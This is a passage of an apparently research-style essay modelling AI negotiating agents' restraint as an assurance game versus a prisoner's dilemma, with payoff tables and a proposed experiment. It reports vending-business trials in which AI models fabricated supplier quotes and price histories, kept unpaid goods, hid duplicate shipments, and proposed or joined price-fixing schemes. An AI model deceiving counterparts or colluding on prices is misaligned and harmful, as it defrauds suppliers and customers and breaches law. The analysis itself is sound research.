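# Restraint on AI agents as an assurance game among the people and firms they serve

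## The claim and the two games behind it

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or a firm with little supervision. It can write messages, compare offers, bargain, book and pay. As people and firms hand over more of this work, their agents deal with each other more often, and an agent that never deceives or exploits may lose money for its owner when the agents around it are free to do so. One view, from game theory, holds that many users and firms would accept honest agents if they could be sure that everyone else's agents were equally honest, and that what stops them is the lack of a guarantee, not selfishness. Whether that is true depends on whether these users and firms are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

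Suppose two supermarket chains buy from the same suppliers, each through a purchasing agent. Either agent can bluff by telling a supplier that another supplier has quoted a lower price when none has. If only one chain's agent bluffs, that chain buys more cheaply, and the honest chain has to compete with goods it paid more for. If both agents bluff, suppliers stop believing any quote, raise their opening prices to allow for bluffing, and every purchase takes longer. Both chains might well prefer a market without bluffing to this one, but neither can inspect the other's agent.

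Large buyers already purchase this way. Walmart uses agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), and three other vendors manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other big companies. The bluff has also occurred, at least in simulation. Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run small businesses. In one trial, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

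Newer models did no better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, all of which deceived suppliers. Each model started with $500 and a vending machine, and had one simulated year to make as much money as it could. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Average final balances were $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Because all three models deceived suppliers, these balances don't show how much the deceit earned them.

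### Terms, and who does the choosing

The principal is the user or firm on whose behalf an agent acts, and the counterpart is the person, firm or other agent it deals with. A restrained agent forgoes some gain for its principal to avoid deceiving, exploiting or burdening others. An aggressive agent takes every gain it can for its principal, whatever the effect on others. In the supermarket case, the chains are the principals and the suppliers are the counterparts, but the relevant contest is between the two chains.

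In other markets, the principal's rival is also its counterpart. Anthropic set up such a market among its own staff, called Project Deal. Employees' Claude agents traded real personal belongings, and no human took part in the bargaining. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less than the weaker ones. The agents differed in skill, so we can learn little about honesty from the result, but it shows that the choice of agent can move money from one principal to another.

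Restraint comes in degrees. An agent can keep quiet about the lowest price its principal would take without deceiving anyone, but inventing an outside offer is plainly deceptive. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models fabricated alternatives to a deal in this way, GPT-o4-mini most of all. An exchange in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) falls somewhere between the two. A seller's agent with a true minimum of $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called this a fair price, and the buyer's agent did not know the minimum. People will disagree about whether a rule of restraint should cover that remark. Anyone who offers a guarantee about rivals' agents has to settle such cases first, or the guarantee will mean different things to different principals.

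The claim also assumes that agents do what their principals want. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, define a "delegation game" as any setting where several principals each delegate to an agent and the agents then interact. They separate problems of control, where an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where the agents work badly together. The claim concerns cooperation. If a chain's agent bluffs against the chain's wishes, the chain has a problem of control, and no promise about the other chain's agent will help with it.

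Three different parties make choices on the principal's side, and they do not stand in the same position.

- **Users** pick an agent from those on offer. An individual selling second-hand goods on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu can let an agent called FishBargain do the haggling. Experimenters have built a bare version of the user's choice: in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), each participant chose one of five artificial agents to play a contribution game in their place. Some of these agents always contributed, one never did, and others responded to what the group gave. The experimenters labelled them only with letters and avoided any talk of fairness.
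- **Firms** deploy an agent. They choose the vendor, write the instructions, and decide which side of their business to automate. A chain that buys from thousands of suppliers multiplies any small gain from bluffing by thousands, and it also has a name to lose.
- **Laboratories** build the underlying model. A laboratory is not the principal when its model buys for a supermarket, but its training shapes what the model will do for every principal who uses it. Its own rivals are other laboratories, and what it stands to lose by building restrained agents is customers.

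A user may be in an assurance game over a used sofa while the laboratory that trained the agent is in a prisoner's dilemma over market share. Applying evidence about one to the other therefore requires a separate argument.

### What a guarantee can do in each game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, though all of them prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In an assurance game, often called the stag hunt, cooperating is best if the others cooperate and defecting is best if they do not. Here a principal cooperates by using a restrained agent and defects by using an aggressive one.

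Now suppose that one chain receives solid proof that its rival's agent will not bluff. In an assurance game, the chain wants an honest agent of its own as soon as it believes the proof, and nobody needs to watch it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the chain still earns more by bluffing and now knows that its rival will not bluff in return. Someone has to enforce the rule on the chain itself by finding out what its agent does and making breaches unprofitable.

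The distinction matters even though a guarantee covering everybody else binds everybody, since each chain is "the other" to its rival. Any rule about the conduct of software will have loopholes, and the two games differ in how principals treat them. A principal in an assurance game who finds a loophole will leave it alone as long as it trusts the others to do the same, whereas a principal in a prisoner's dilemma will use it at once. A fairly light scheme of certificates or disclosure might therefore work in an assurance game, but it would need inspectors and fines behind it in a prisoner's dilemma.

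### The stag hunt and Sen's assurance problem

The stag hunt takes its name from a few lines in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Rousseau supposes that early humans understood that each man had to keep his position to catch a deer. But if a hare ran within reach of one of them, he chased it without scruple and cared little that his companions lost the deer.

Skyrms (2001) puts numbers on the story in *The Stag Hunt*. A hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts it alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching alone. A hunter who thinks his companion is equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so he hunts hare, even though he would prefer a share of the stag. The hunters need what Skyrms calls "a measure of trust" to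 reach the better outcome.

Rousseau's original story is less tidy. His hunter leaves his post because there is a hare in front of him, not because he doubts his companions, and the same passage describes people who gave no thought even to the next day. An observer can't tell whether a hunter deserted out of distrust or appetite, and the same is true of a firm whose agent bluffs.

The name "assurance" comes from *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), in which the economist Amartya Sen examined how much a society should save and invest for later. He compared two games with many players. In the isolation paradox, a form of prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by not contributing, even when all the others contribute. In the assurance problem, a person does better by contributing, but only if all the others do. Peter Hammond's *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008)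 restates both games formally and finds that a single comparison separates them: whether a player gains more by cooperating or by defecting when everyone else cooperates. Players who expect the worst defect in both games.

### One model, two tables

The same comparison decides the supermarket case. The following model and all its numbers are invented for illustration. When both chains use restrained agents, each earns 10. A chain whose agent bluffs against a restrained rival gains g = 3. The chain left as the only restrained one loses l = 9, and when both bluff each loses d = 3. The last quantity, m, is the principal's own dislike of using an aggressive agent, in the same units as the money, and the chain bears it whenever its agent bluffs. The payoffs to a chain are then:

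- both restrained: 10
- only its own agent aggressive: 10 + g − m
- only its own agent restrained: 10 − l
- both aggressive: 10 − d − m

With m = 1, the chains dislike bluffing only a little. Each cell lists chain A's payoff first and chain B's second.

| m = 1: prisoner's dilemma | B restrained | B aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrained** | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| **A aggressive** | 12, 1 | 6, 6 |

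If B holds back, A earns 12 by bluffing and 10 by holding back. If B bluffs, A earns 6 by bluffing and 1 by holding back. A therefore bluffs in either case. B reasons the same way, so each earns 6, when both could have earned 10 by holding back.

With m = 4 the market is the same and only the principals differ.

| m = 4: assurance game | B restrained | B aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrained** | 10, 10 | 1, 9 |
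| **A aggressive** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

Chain A now does better with restraint if B is restrained (10 versus 9), but still does better by bluffing if B bluffs (3 versus 1). Mutual restraint (10, 10) and mutual bluffing (3, 3) are both stable, and which one the chains reach depends on what each expects the other to do. A chain's critical belief is the lowest probability of the other's restraint at which its own restraint has at least as high an expected payoff as bluffing.

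If m rises to 7, the four payoffs, in the order listed above, become 10, 6, 1 and 0. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does, by 10 to 6 or by 1 to 0, so the chain needs no assurance.

Restraint is the best response to restraint when 10 > 10 + g − m, or m > g. Aggression is the best response to aggression when 10 − d − m > 10 − l, or m < l − d. The game is therefore an assurance game when m lies between g and l − d, which here are 3 and 6, and a prisoner's dilemma when m is below 3.

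This window exists only if l is greater than g + d, which means that being the only honest firm in the market must be very damaging. If the lone honest chain had lost only 5, l − d would be 2, and no value of m would produce an assurance game. The claim about missing guarantees therefore fits best where aggression seriously harms whoever abstains from it, and it does not cover markets where an honest bargainer does only a little worse.

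*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among learning agents, distinguishes the two games by motive. In the stag hunt, players defect out of fear that their partner won't cooperate, and in the prisoner's dilemma they also defect out of greed. In the model, greed is what a chain gains by bluffing against an honest rival, g − m, and fear is what it saves by bluffing against a bluffer, l − d − m. At m = 1, greed is 2 and fear is 5. At m = 4, greed is −1, and fear, at 2, is the only remaining motive to bluff. A guarantee about the rival can remove fear but doesn't change greed.

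### What m has to carry

The claim therefore depends heavily on m. Hammond shows that a strong enough "warm glow", the term economists use to explain why people give to public goods, means defection is no longer the better choice in every case. He doesn't address what might produce the glow, which is the main difficulty for AI agents, because m has to exceed g in the same units. A person selling a sofa may well dislike lying more than they value the extra ten dollars. But if a chain stands to gain three million from bluffing, the dislike has to be worth more than three million to whoever decides, and it is not obvious that a purchasing department's discomfort grows with the size of the contract. The claim seems more plausible for users than for firms, though fear of exposure can partly substitute for conscience in a firm.

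Law can add to m. A chain with m = 1 is in an assurance game if it expects a penalty of more than 2 for bluffing, and restraint is its best choice in every case if it expects more than 5. So a fine too weak to end bluffing by itself may still create an assurance game, in which chains can stop bluffing once they are confident that others will too.

Repeated dealing can have a similar effect without changing what people care about. Skyrms starts from a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. He then adds a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one, so the game lasts two and a half rounds on average. Players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other side defects and then defects in every later round. Two trigger players average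 7.5 each in total. A constant defector who meets a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for an average total of 7. Two constant defectors average 5 each, and a trigger player who meets a constant defector averages 4. These payoffs make the repeated game a stag hunt. Skyrms adds that the problem of cooperation has only changed its form, since the trigger strategy is the better choice only for someone who expects others to use it too.

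A further problem for purchasing agents is that the trigger works only if others discover the defection. A supplier told of a competitor's lower quote may never learn that the quote didn't exist, and the rival chain is even less likely to find out.

Principals need not all have the same m. A conditional cooperator cooperates more the more others cooperate or are expected to, as a chain with m = 4 does in the model. A free rider defects even when sure that the others will cooperate, as a chain with m = 1 would. One market can contain both. The claim is about "many" principals, not all, so much depends on how many are free riders and whether the rest can identify them. Watching the market will not settle this, because two chains with m = 1 end up bluffing, and so do two chains with m = 4 that distrust each other.

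### People outside the game

Both tables list only the chains' payoffs. Suppliers lose money when the chains' agents bluff, but the size of that loss doesn't change the numbers. The same is true for anyone else the agents affect who has no agent in the contest. Harm to these outsiders can lead to restraint through m, if the principals mind the harm, or through law. If the chains agree on restraint for their own reasons, the suppliers benefit only incidentally.

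Suppose that mutual bluffing squeezes the suppliers so hard that each chain gains 2 instead of losing 3 (d = −2). With m = 1, each chain earns 11 when both bluff and 10 when neither does. Neither chain would then want a rule that kept both of them honest, and the suppliers would pay for the bluffing.

Agreement among principals can itself be harmful. TechRepublic reports that in the earlier Andon Labs trial, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices with competing sellers. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. It then broke 11 of these truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. A reliable way for sellers to bind each other's agents would have prevented these betrayals, but customers were better off with the truces broken.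 Whatever lets two chains trust each other's agents not to bluff could equally let two sellers trust each other's agents not to cut prices, and the principals' payoffs give no reason to prefer the honest use.

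## Which choices would show that principals want assurance

A market full of bluffing agents could be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, so evidence for the claim has to come from particular choices. Support for a binding rule is the easiest evidence to collect, because a researcher only has to ask users or firms whether they would accept a law that held every agent to honest dealing. But players in both games would rather have a rule that binds everyone than no rule, so their support doesn't show which game they are in. In the supermarket example, a chain that dislikes bluffing only a little (m = 1) earns 10 under a rule for both chains and 6 without it. A chain that dislikes it more (m = 4) earns 10 with the rule and 3 without. Both should vote for the rule, and so should a chain with m = 7, which would hold back even if its rival bluffed.

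### Schelling's hockey players

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with a *Newsweek* story about ice hockey. Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins had suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick, and the magazine asked why players still skated without helmets. One player said it was foolish, but he didn't wear one because the others didn't. If the league made helmets compulsory, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind." According to the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots, yet invariably skate without helmets when the choice is left to them.

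The players in the *Newsweek* story gave different reasons for not wearing helmets. Many believed that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage. Others feared the ridicule of opponents, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull cited vanity. A player who thought helmets slowed him down and one who only feared looking timid among bareheaded players would both have voted for a rule requiring helmets. They would act differently if every other player wore a helmet and the league left them free to choose. The first would take his off to gain an advantage, as in a prisoner's dilemma, while the second would keep his on, as in an assurance game.

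Schelling made the same distinction more generally, between improved outcomes that are self-enforcing once people confidently expect them and those that need coercion or an enforceable contract. He suggested that weapons might be an example of the first kind, since a person may want to carry one if everybody else does but not if everybody else is unarmed. If so, reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody can ban weapons.

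What separates the two games is therefore what a principal does when the others are certainly restrained and the principal remains free.

| Type of principal | Vote on a rule for all | If rivals are certainly aggressive | If rivals are certainly restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | for | aggressive | aggressive |
| Conditional cooperator | for | aggressive | restrained |
| Unconditional cooperator | for | restrained | restrained |

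Willingness to pay for proof about rivals also doesn't distinguish principals who want assurance from those who want to exploit honest rivals. If its rival becomes honest, a chain with m = 1 that stays free to bluff earns 12 instead of 6. A chain with m = 4 would then become honest too, and its earnings would rise from 3 to 10. Both would pay well for a certificate on the rival's agent, but the chain with m = 1 would use it to find an honest rival to bluff.

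### The choice in the laboratory

Experimenters have long studied the case in the table's last column with a simpler game, the sequential prisoner's dilemma. One player moves first, and the other sees that move before responding. If the first player cooperates, the second knows it, so fear of the other player cannot explain a defection. A second mover who cares only about money always defects.

Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran the game with British and American participants and found that the first mover's choice influenced cooperation more than anything else they studied. They took this as evidence of reciprocation rather than unconditional altruism. But reciprocation fell as its material cost rose, and cooperation declined as participants repeated the game.

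Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, measured how the same individuals responded to different costs. They recruited online workers and students at the University of Nottingham, 249 of whom completed the experiment. Each person played eight sequential games with a partner and learned no results until the end. Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500 points. A second mover who defected on a cooperator received 600 or 800 points and left the first mover with between 20 and 180. Participants stated in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, and were paid for one game drawn at random.

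| Second mover's strategy, all eight games together | Online workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only after cooperation | 38% | 37% |
| Always defect | 45% | 53% |
| Always cooperate | 12% | 7% |
| Cooperate only after defection | 5% | 3% |

Adding the rows shows that 17 per cent of the online workers' strategies cooperated with a defector and 50 per cent with a cooperator. Among the students, the figures were 10 and 44 per cent. Knowing that the other player had cooperated thus moved about a third of the choices from defection to cooperation, but about half were still defections even when the player had no defection to fear.

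Conditional cooperation also fell when the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rose. Baader and colleagues raised that payoff from 600 to 800 and found a fall in all eight of their comparisons, five of them statistically significant. The largest fall was among online workers, from 44 to 27 per cent. Clark and Sefton had earlier doubled the payoff, using different people in each condition, and also found significantly less conditional cooperation.

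More than 70 per cent of both the online workers and the students changed strategy at least once across the eight games, and only 13 per cent of the workers and 10 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators in all eight. "Conditional cooperator" therefore describes how a person plays a particular game. The same user may be in an assurance game when bluffing would bring in ten dollars and in a prisoner's dilemma when it would bring in a thousand.

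These shares may also overstate what a guarantee would do for users of AI agents. In the laboratory, the first mover takes a risk by cooperating, and the second mover can return the favour. A firm has no such favour to return when its rivals hold back because the law compels them.

Results from repeated games are more encouraging but harder to interpret. *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games* compares prisoner's dilemmas in which players move at the same time with ones in which they take turns. In theory, the order of moves does not change the conditions under which mutual cooperation can last. Yet when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate, taking turns raised cooperation among experienced players by around 40 percentage points. This suggests that many players had been holding back because they were unsure about the other player. But a selfish second mover may also cooperate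 in one round so that the partner cooperates in the next, and only a game played once excludes that motive.

### Inequity aversion as a second source of restraint

A second mover who returns cooperation ranks mutual cooperation above exploiting the other player, even though exploitation pays more. The sociologist Peter Kollock reported in 1998 that some players have this ranking. Their monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but their preferences make it an assurance game. In the supermarket model, the ranking comes from m, a dislike of using an aggressive agent. It can also come from inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal results.

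The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave this idea its standard form in 1999. In their model a person's utility is their own earnings minus a penalty for any gap between these and the other player's earnings. Each unit by which the person is behind costs α, and each unit by which the person is ahead costs β. A second mover who returns cooperation in the experiment by Baader and colleagues gets 500, the same as the partner, and pays no penalty. One who defects gets the temptation payoff T, leaves the partner with S, and has a utility of T − β(T − S). Returning cooperation is better when

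β > (T − 500) / (T − S).

With T = 600 and S = 20, the threshold is 100/580, or 0.17. With T = 800 and S = 180, it is 300/620, or 0.48. Someone with a β of 0.3 would return cooperation in the first game and defect in the second. The next table orders the eight games by this threshold and shows the share of conditional cooperators that Baader and colleagues found in each.

| T | S | Threshold for β | Online workers | Students |
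|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20 | 0.17 | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| 600 | 40 | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| 600 | 90 | 0.20 | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| 600 | 180 | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 800 | 20 | 0.38 | 38.7% | 32.9% |
| 800 | 40 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
| 800 | 90 | 0.42 | 33.0% | 28.0% |
| 800 | 180 | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

The shares fall as the threshold rises, though not at every step. Selfish players who sometimes make mistakes could produce a similar pattern, so Baader and colleagues ran a further study to separate error from concern for the other player. In a laboratory, 97 second movers responded to cooperation in 64 games with varying payoffs. Twelve per cent always took the larger payoff for themselves and 6 per cent always cooperated. Most of the others varied their responses with the payoffs, and in the statistical model 66 per cent of all second movers placed a significantly positive weight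 on the other player's earnings.

Ahn, Ostrom and Walker (2003), in *Heterogeneous Preferences and Collective Action*, compared inequity aversion with simple altruism, using experiments and surveys on two-person dilemmas. Inequity aversion explained a substantial share of the preferences and behaviour that self-interest did not, and adding altruism did not significantly improve the explanation. But Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006) had the same people play four games and found that inequity aversion predicted the group's behaviour better than each person's. A researcher who wants to know how a given principal would treat restrained rivals should probably pose that choice directly, rather than infer the answer from how the person divides money in another game.

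Inequity aversion can turn the supermarket case into an assurance game even if neither chain minds bluffing (m = 0). A chain that bluffs against an honest rival earns 13 while the rival earns 1. Its aversion to that gap of 12 lowers the outcome's value to it by 12β, so it prefers mutual honesty, which pays 10, if β is above 0.25. If its rival bluffs, it will always bluff too, because honesty would leave it poorer and far behind. Unlike a large enough moral cost, which makes a chain honest whatever its rival does, inequity aversion alone can make a chain honest only if it is assured that its rival will be honest too.

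Real chains probably do not mind profiting at each other's expense, since competing firms usually try to get ahead. Two neighbours selling bicycles on the same site might well mind. If inequity aversion produces much of the restraint in the laboratory, that is one more reason to expect the claim to hold better for users than for firms.

### A test for users of AI agents

No published study appears to have offered people who use AI agents the choice that would show whether they want assurance. In the 2021 experiment on collective-risk dilemmas, participants picked an artificial agent to play for them, but the agents differed in how much they gave to a group, and none could deceive anyone. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are only examples.

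Each participant sells a used item through one of two agents, in competition with ten other sellers of similar items. One agent describes the item truthfully and never invents an offer. The other hides faults and makes up competing bids whenever this raises the price. The buyers are real people who spend their own money and have agreed to trade in a market where some agents deceive. Participants keep what their agent earns and never deal with the same people again. Before choosing, they see what each agent earns on average in each situation. Otherwise some might avoid the restrained agent because they think it negotiates poorly, and the experimenters would mistake them for free riders.

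Participants then say which agent they want in each of six situations, where 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or all 10 of their rivals use the restrained one. The experimenters draw one of these situations at random, assemble a matching market from sellers who have already chosen, and pay everyone according to the result. This makes every guarantee true and means that any answer could cost the participant money.

Each person's answers form a response curve. If gains and losses vary in proportion to the number of restrained rivals, sellers with the supermarket model's payoffs would answer as follows, where A is the aggressive agent and R is the restrained one.

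| Restrained rivals out of ten | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, free rider | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| m = 4, conditional cooperator | A | A | A | A | R | R |
| m = 5, conditional cooperator | A | A | R | R | R | R |
| m = 7, unconditional cooperator | R | R | R | R | R | R |

An experiment that stopped at six restrained rivals would count the seller with m = 4 as a free rider. Experimenters also need to record individual answers. If half the participants choose restraint at some level, they can't tell from that average whether these are conditional cooperators who have just switched or people who would have chosen restraint anyway. Schelling's method for combining such answers is to count, for each number of people who cooperate, how many would then prefer to cooperate themselves. The count at zero is the number who need no assurance, and the count at ten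 is the most who could be expected to choose restraint without enforcement, given a guarantee about their rivals.

#### A vote followed by an opt-out

The experiment should also test whether people who support a rule would follow it voluntarily. Participants first vote in private on a rule that would give every seller the restrained agent. If it passes, the experimenters tell some of its supporters that they may switch to the aggressive agent without penalty or publicity, while the other ten sellers must follow the rule. A free rider would switch, but a conditional cooperator would have no reason to. The proportion who switch is an estimate of how much of the rule's support came from people who wanted it mainly to restrain others.

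Some people would stay with the restrained agent out of inertia. To check for this, half of the people offered the opt-out could start with no agent and have to pick one.

A rule can also change how people see a choice, apart from any assurance it gives. Schelling observed that wearing a helmet voluntarily may seem cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a seller with an honest agent might look naive when honesty is optional but normal when it is compulsory. People who like to repay favours would be less inclined towards restraint when a rule compels their rivals, because those rivals have done them no favour. The experimenters can measure the net effect by comparing markets where all ten rivals chose restraint freely with markets where a rule imposed it on them.

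#### Polite answers

An example in Schelling's article suggests that people may not do what they say they will. After seeing Green's injury, the player Don Awrey declared that he was going to start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he did not wear one.

Money and privacy make participants less tempted to give an answer that makes them look good, but the names of the agents matter too. Few people will readily pick something called "the dishonest agent" in front of a researcher. Baader and colleagues labelled the options in their games A and B. With AI agents, however, letters alone would hide the deception that a principal might object to. Half the participants could therefore read a plain description of what each agent does, while the other half see only letters and earnings. The difference between the groups' choices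 would show how much knowing about the deception matters, though some of it may still come from wanting to look good.

#### Mistaken beliefs about rivals

People often explain their own aggression by what they expect of others. *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma* reports that participants tended to expect second movers to behave as they themselves did in that role. A free rider will therefore tend to expect free riding, and may honestly give distrust as the reason for using an aggressive agent. Surveys that ask users why they don't hold back would mistake such a person for someone who needs assurance.

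Guaranteeing the number of restrained rivals removes this problem only if participants believe the guarantee. To check, the experimenters could pay participants for accurate guesses about how many rivals use restrained agents, once before announcing the number and once after. If someone still guesses four after hearing that all ten rivals are restrained, their choice of an aggressive agent may come from fear, and the experimenters should not count them as a free rider.

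#### Larger stakes, and firms

Online workers in Baader and colleagues' experiment earned $4.59 on average, far less than a purchasing contract is worth. Experimenters should therefore vary the extra profit from the aggressive agent widely between markets, to find the point at which most conditional cooperators give up restraint. They could also vary how much the rivals lose while holding that extra profit constant. Inequity aversion predicts more restraint when rivals lose more, whereas a fixed dislike of lying predicts no change.

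To learn about firms, researchers would have to recruit managers who choose agents for an employer and are responsible for its profits. A manager may personally prefer an honest agent and still choose the aggressive one because the board compares the firm's results with its competitors', a pressure that students selling their own bicycles don't face.

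## Theory of how mutual restraint unravels

Suppose an experiment of this kind found that each supermarket chain would hold back if its rival did (m = 4). They could still end up bluffing, because mutual bluffing is also an equilibrium. Whether restraint lasts depends on how confident each chain has to be that the other will hold back.

### The critical belief

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), distinguished payoff-dominant equilibria from risk-dominant ones. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium does, and gives someone more. It is risk-dominant if it is the safer choice for players who are unsure what the others will do. In a game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one a player loses more by being the only one to leave. A chain that abandons mutual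 restraint gets 9 instead of 10, a loss of 1, while a chain that abandons mutual bluffing gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Mutual bluffing is therefore risk-dominant, although mutual restraint is payoff-dominant.

The critical belief shows how much confidence restraint requires. If a chain thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoffs are:

- restraint: 10 − (1 − p)l
- bluffing: 10 − m + pg − (1 − p)d

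Restraint is at least as good when m ≥ pg + (1 − p)(l − d). Solving for p gives the critical belief:

p* = (l − d − m) / (l − d − g)

With g = 3, l = 9, d = 3 and m = 4, p* is 2/3. A chain that assumes even odds expects 5.5 from restraint and 6 from bluffing, so it bluffs. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher expected payoff at even odds, so restraint is risk-dominant only if p* is below one half. Here that requires m above 4.5.

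A small expected fine can therefore make a large difference. One that raises m from 4 to 5 lowers the critical belief from 2/3 to 1/3. Greater harm to a lone honest chain raises the critical belief, which would be 5/6 if l were 12 instead of 9. This is awkward for the claim about missing assurance. An assurance game exists only when l is large, so the markets that fit the claim best are also the ones where principals need the most assurance.

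### Doubts about the other side's doubts

Two chains that both prefer an honest market may still struggle to reach two-thirds confidence, because each has to allow for the other's doubts as well as its own. In the standard analysis, *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson supposed that each player sees the payoffs with a small error. They proved that, in games with two players and two choices, the players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the error shrinks towards zero.

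Suppose m is mainly an expected fine, the same for both chains, and each chain relies on its own lawyers' estimate of it, which may be slightly too high or too low. A chain whose lawyers estimate 2.9 will bluff whatever its rival does. A chain whose lawyers estimate 3.1 would like to hold back if its rival did, but it would have to be 97 per cent sure that the rival will. It can't be that sure, because the rival's lawyers may well have estimated less than 3, and then the rival will certainly bluff. So this chain bluffs too. A chain with an estimate of 3.2 then has to allow for rivals at 3.1 who bluff, and the same reasoning continues to higher estimates.

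The same reasoning works downwards from 6, since a chain with an estimate above 6 holds back whatever its rival does. A chain with an estimate of 5.9 needs only a 3 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, so it holds back too, and so does one at 5.8. The two lines of reasoning meet at 4.5. A chain with that estimate thinks its rival's is as likely to be higher as lower, and it needs exactly even odds that its rival will hold back. Every chain with a lower estimate bluffs, including one at 4.

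Both chains at 4 are almost certain that they are in an assurance game and that their rival is too. They still bluff because neither can rule out a long series of doubts about what the other thinks. Learning that a rival means well is therefore of limited use. Proof of how the rival's agent will behave helps far more because it fixes p directly.

Few purchasing managers reason through that many steps, but they may not have to. MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) describes the risk-dominant choice as roughly the best response to a uniform belief, which here means thinking the rival is equally likely to bluff or hold back. A manager who has no idea what the rival will do therefore reaches the same answer. According to Harrison's *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, later work extended the result to games with many players and many choices, and experiments strongly support the approach.

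### Occasional errors

Bluffing can also win without anyone thinking about anyone else's beliefs. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models players who move towards whichever choice is currently doing better and occasionally switch at random. If random switches are rare, the players spend nearly all their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium over a very long period.

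Mutual restraint can unravel because universal honesty is easier to leave by accident than universal bluffing. Suppose 30 chains with m = 4 share a market, and their gains and losses vary in proportion to the number of honest rivals. Each chain chooses the best response to the previous round, but has a one-in-ten chance of doing the opposite. When all 30 are honest, ten have to bluff by mistake in the same round before the rest prefer bluffing too, which happens about once in 2,200 rounds. When all 30 bluff, 21 have to be honest by mistake in the same round before honesty lasts, which happens about once in 170 trillion rounds.

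If each round is an annual contract, even 2,200 rounds would take 2,200 years, and with 300 chains it would take far longer. The result also requires errors to be about equally common in both directions, and it depends on how players learn. Robson and Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that players can settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium if they imitate whoever is most successful.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for AI agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that different people may use copies, or near copies, of the same software agent. If 20 of the 30 chains use one model, a single faulty update could make all 20 agents bluff on the same day. A single correction could also make all 20 honest at once, which would almost never happen through independent errors.

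### Many principals

With many principals, the critical belief becomes a critical share of rivals who hold back. For choices of this kind, Schelling drew two curves showing the payoff of each option as more of the others cooperate. If a share s of rivals hold back and m = 4, restraint yields 1 + 9s and bluffing yields 3 + 6s. The curves cross at s = 2/3, and everyone prefers restraint above that point and bluffing below it. Schelling noted that people can get trapped at the worse end, each waiting for the others to switch.

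A group of principals can gain by holding back together even if it is too small to induce the others to do the same. When everyone bluffs, each earns 3. Restrained principals earn more than this once they make up over two ninths of the market (about 22 per cent). Between two ninths and two thirds, every member is better off than before the group formed but would do even better by leaving. The group therefore needs a contract with penalties until it reaches two thirds of the market, after which its members have no reason to leave.

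Schelling's curves give everyone the same payoffs. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, instead gave each person a threshold, the proportion of the group they would have to see join before they joined too. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else joins.

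The two crowds are almost identical, so Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." For the same reason, a market in which nearly every agent bluffs may have almost the same mix of principals as one in which hardly any agents do.

#### A worked cascade

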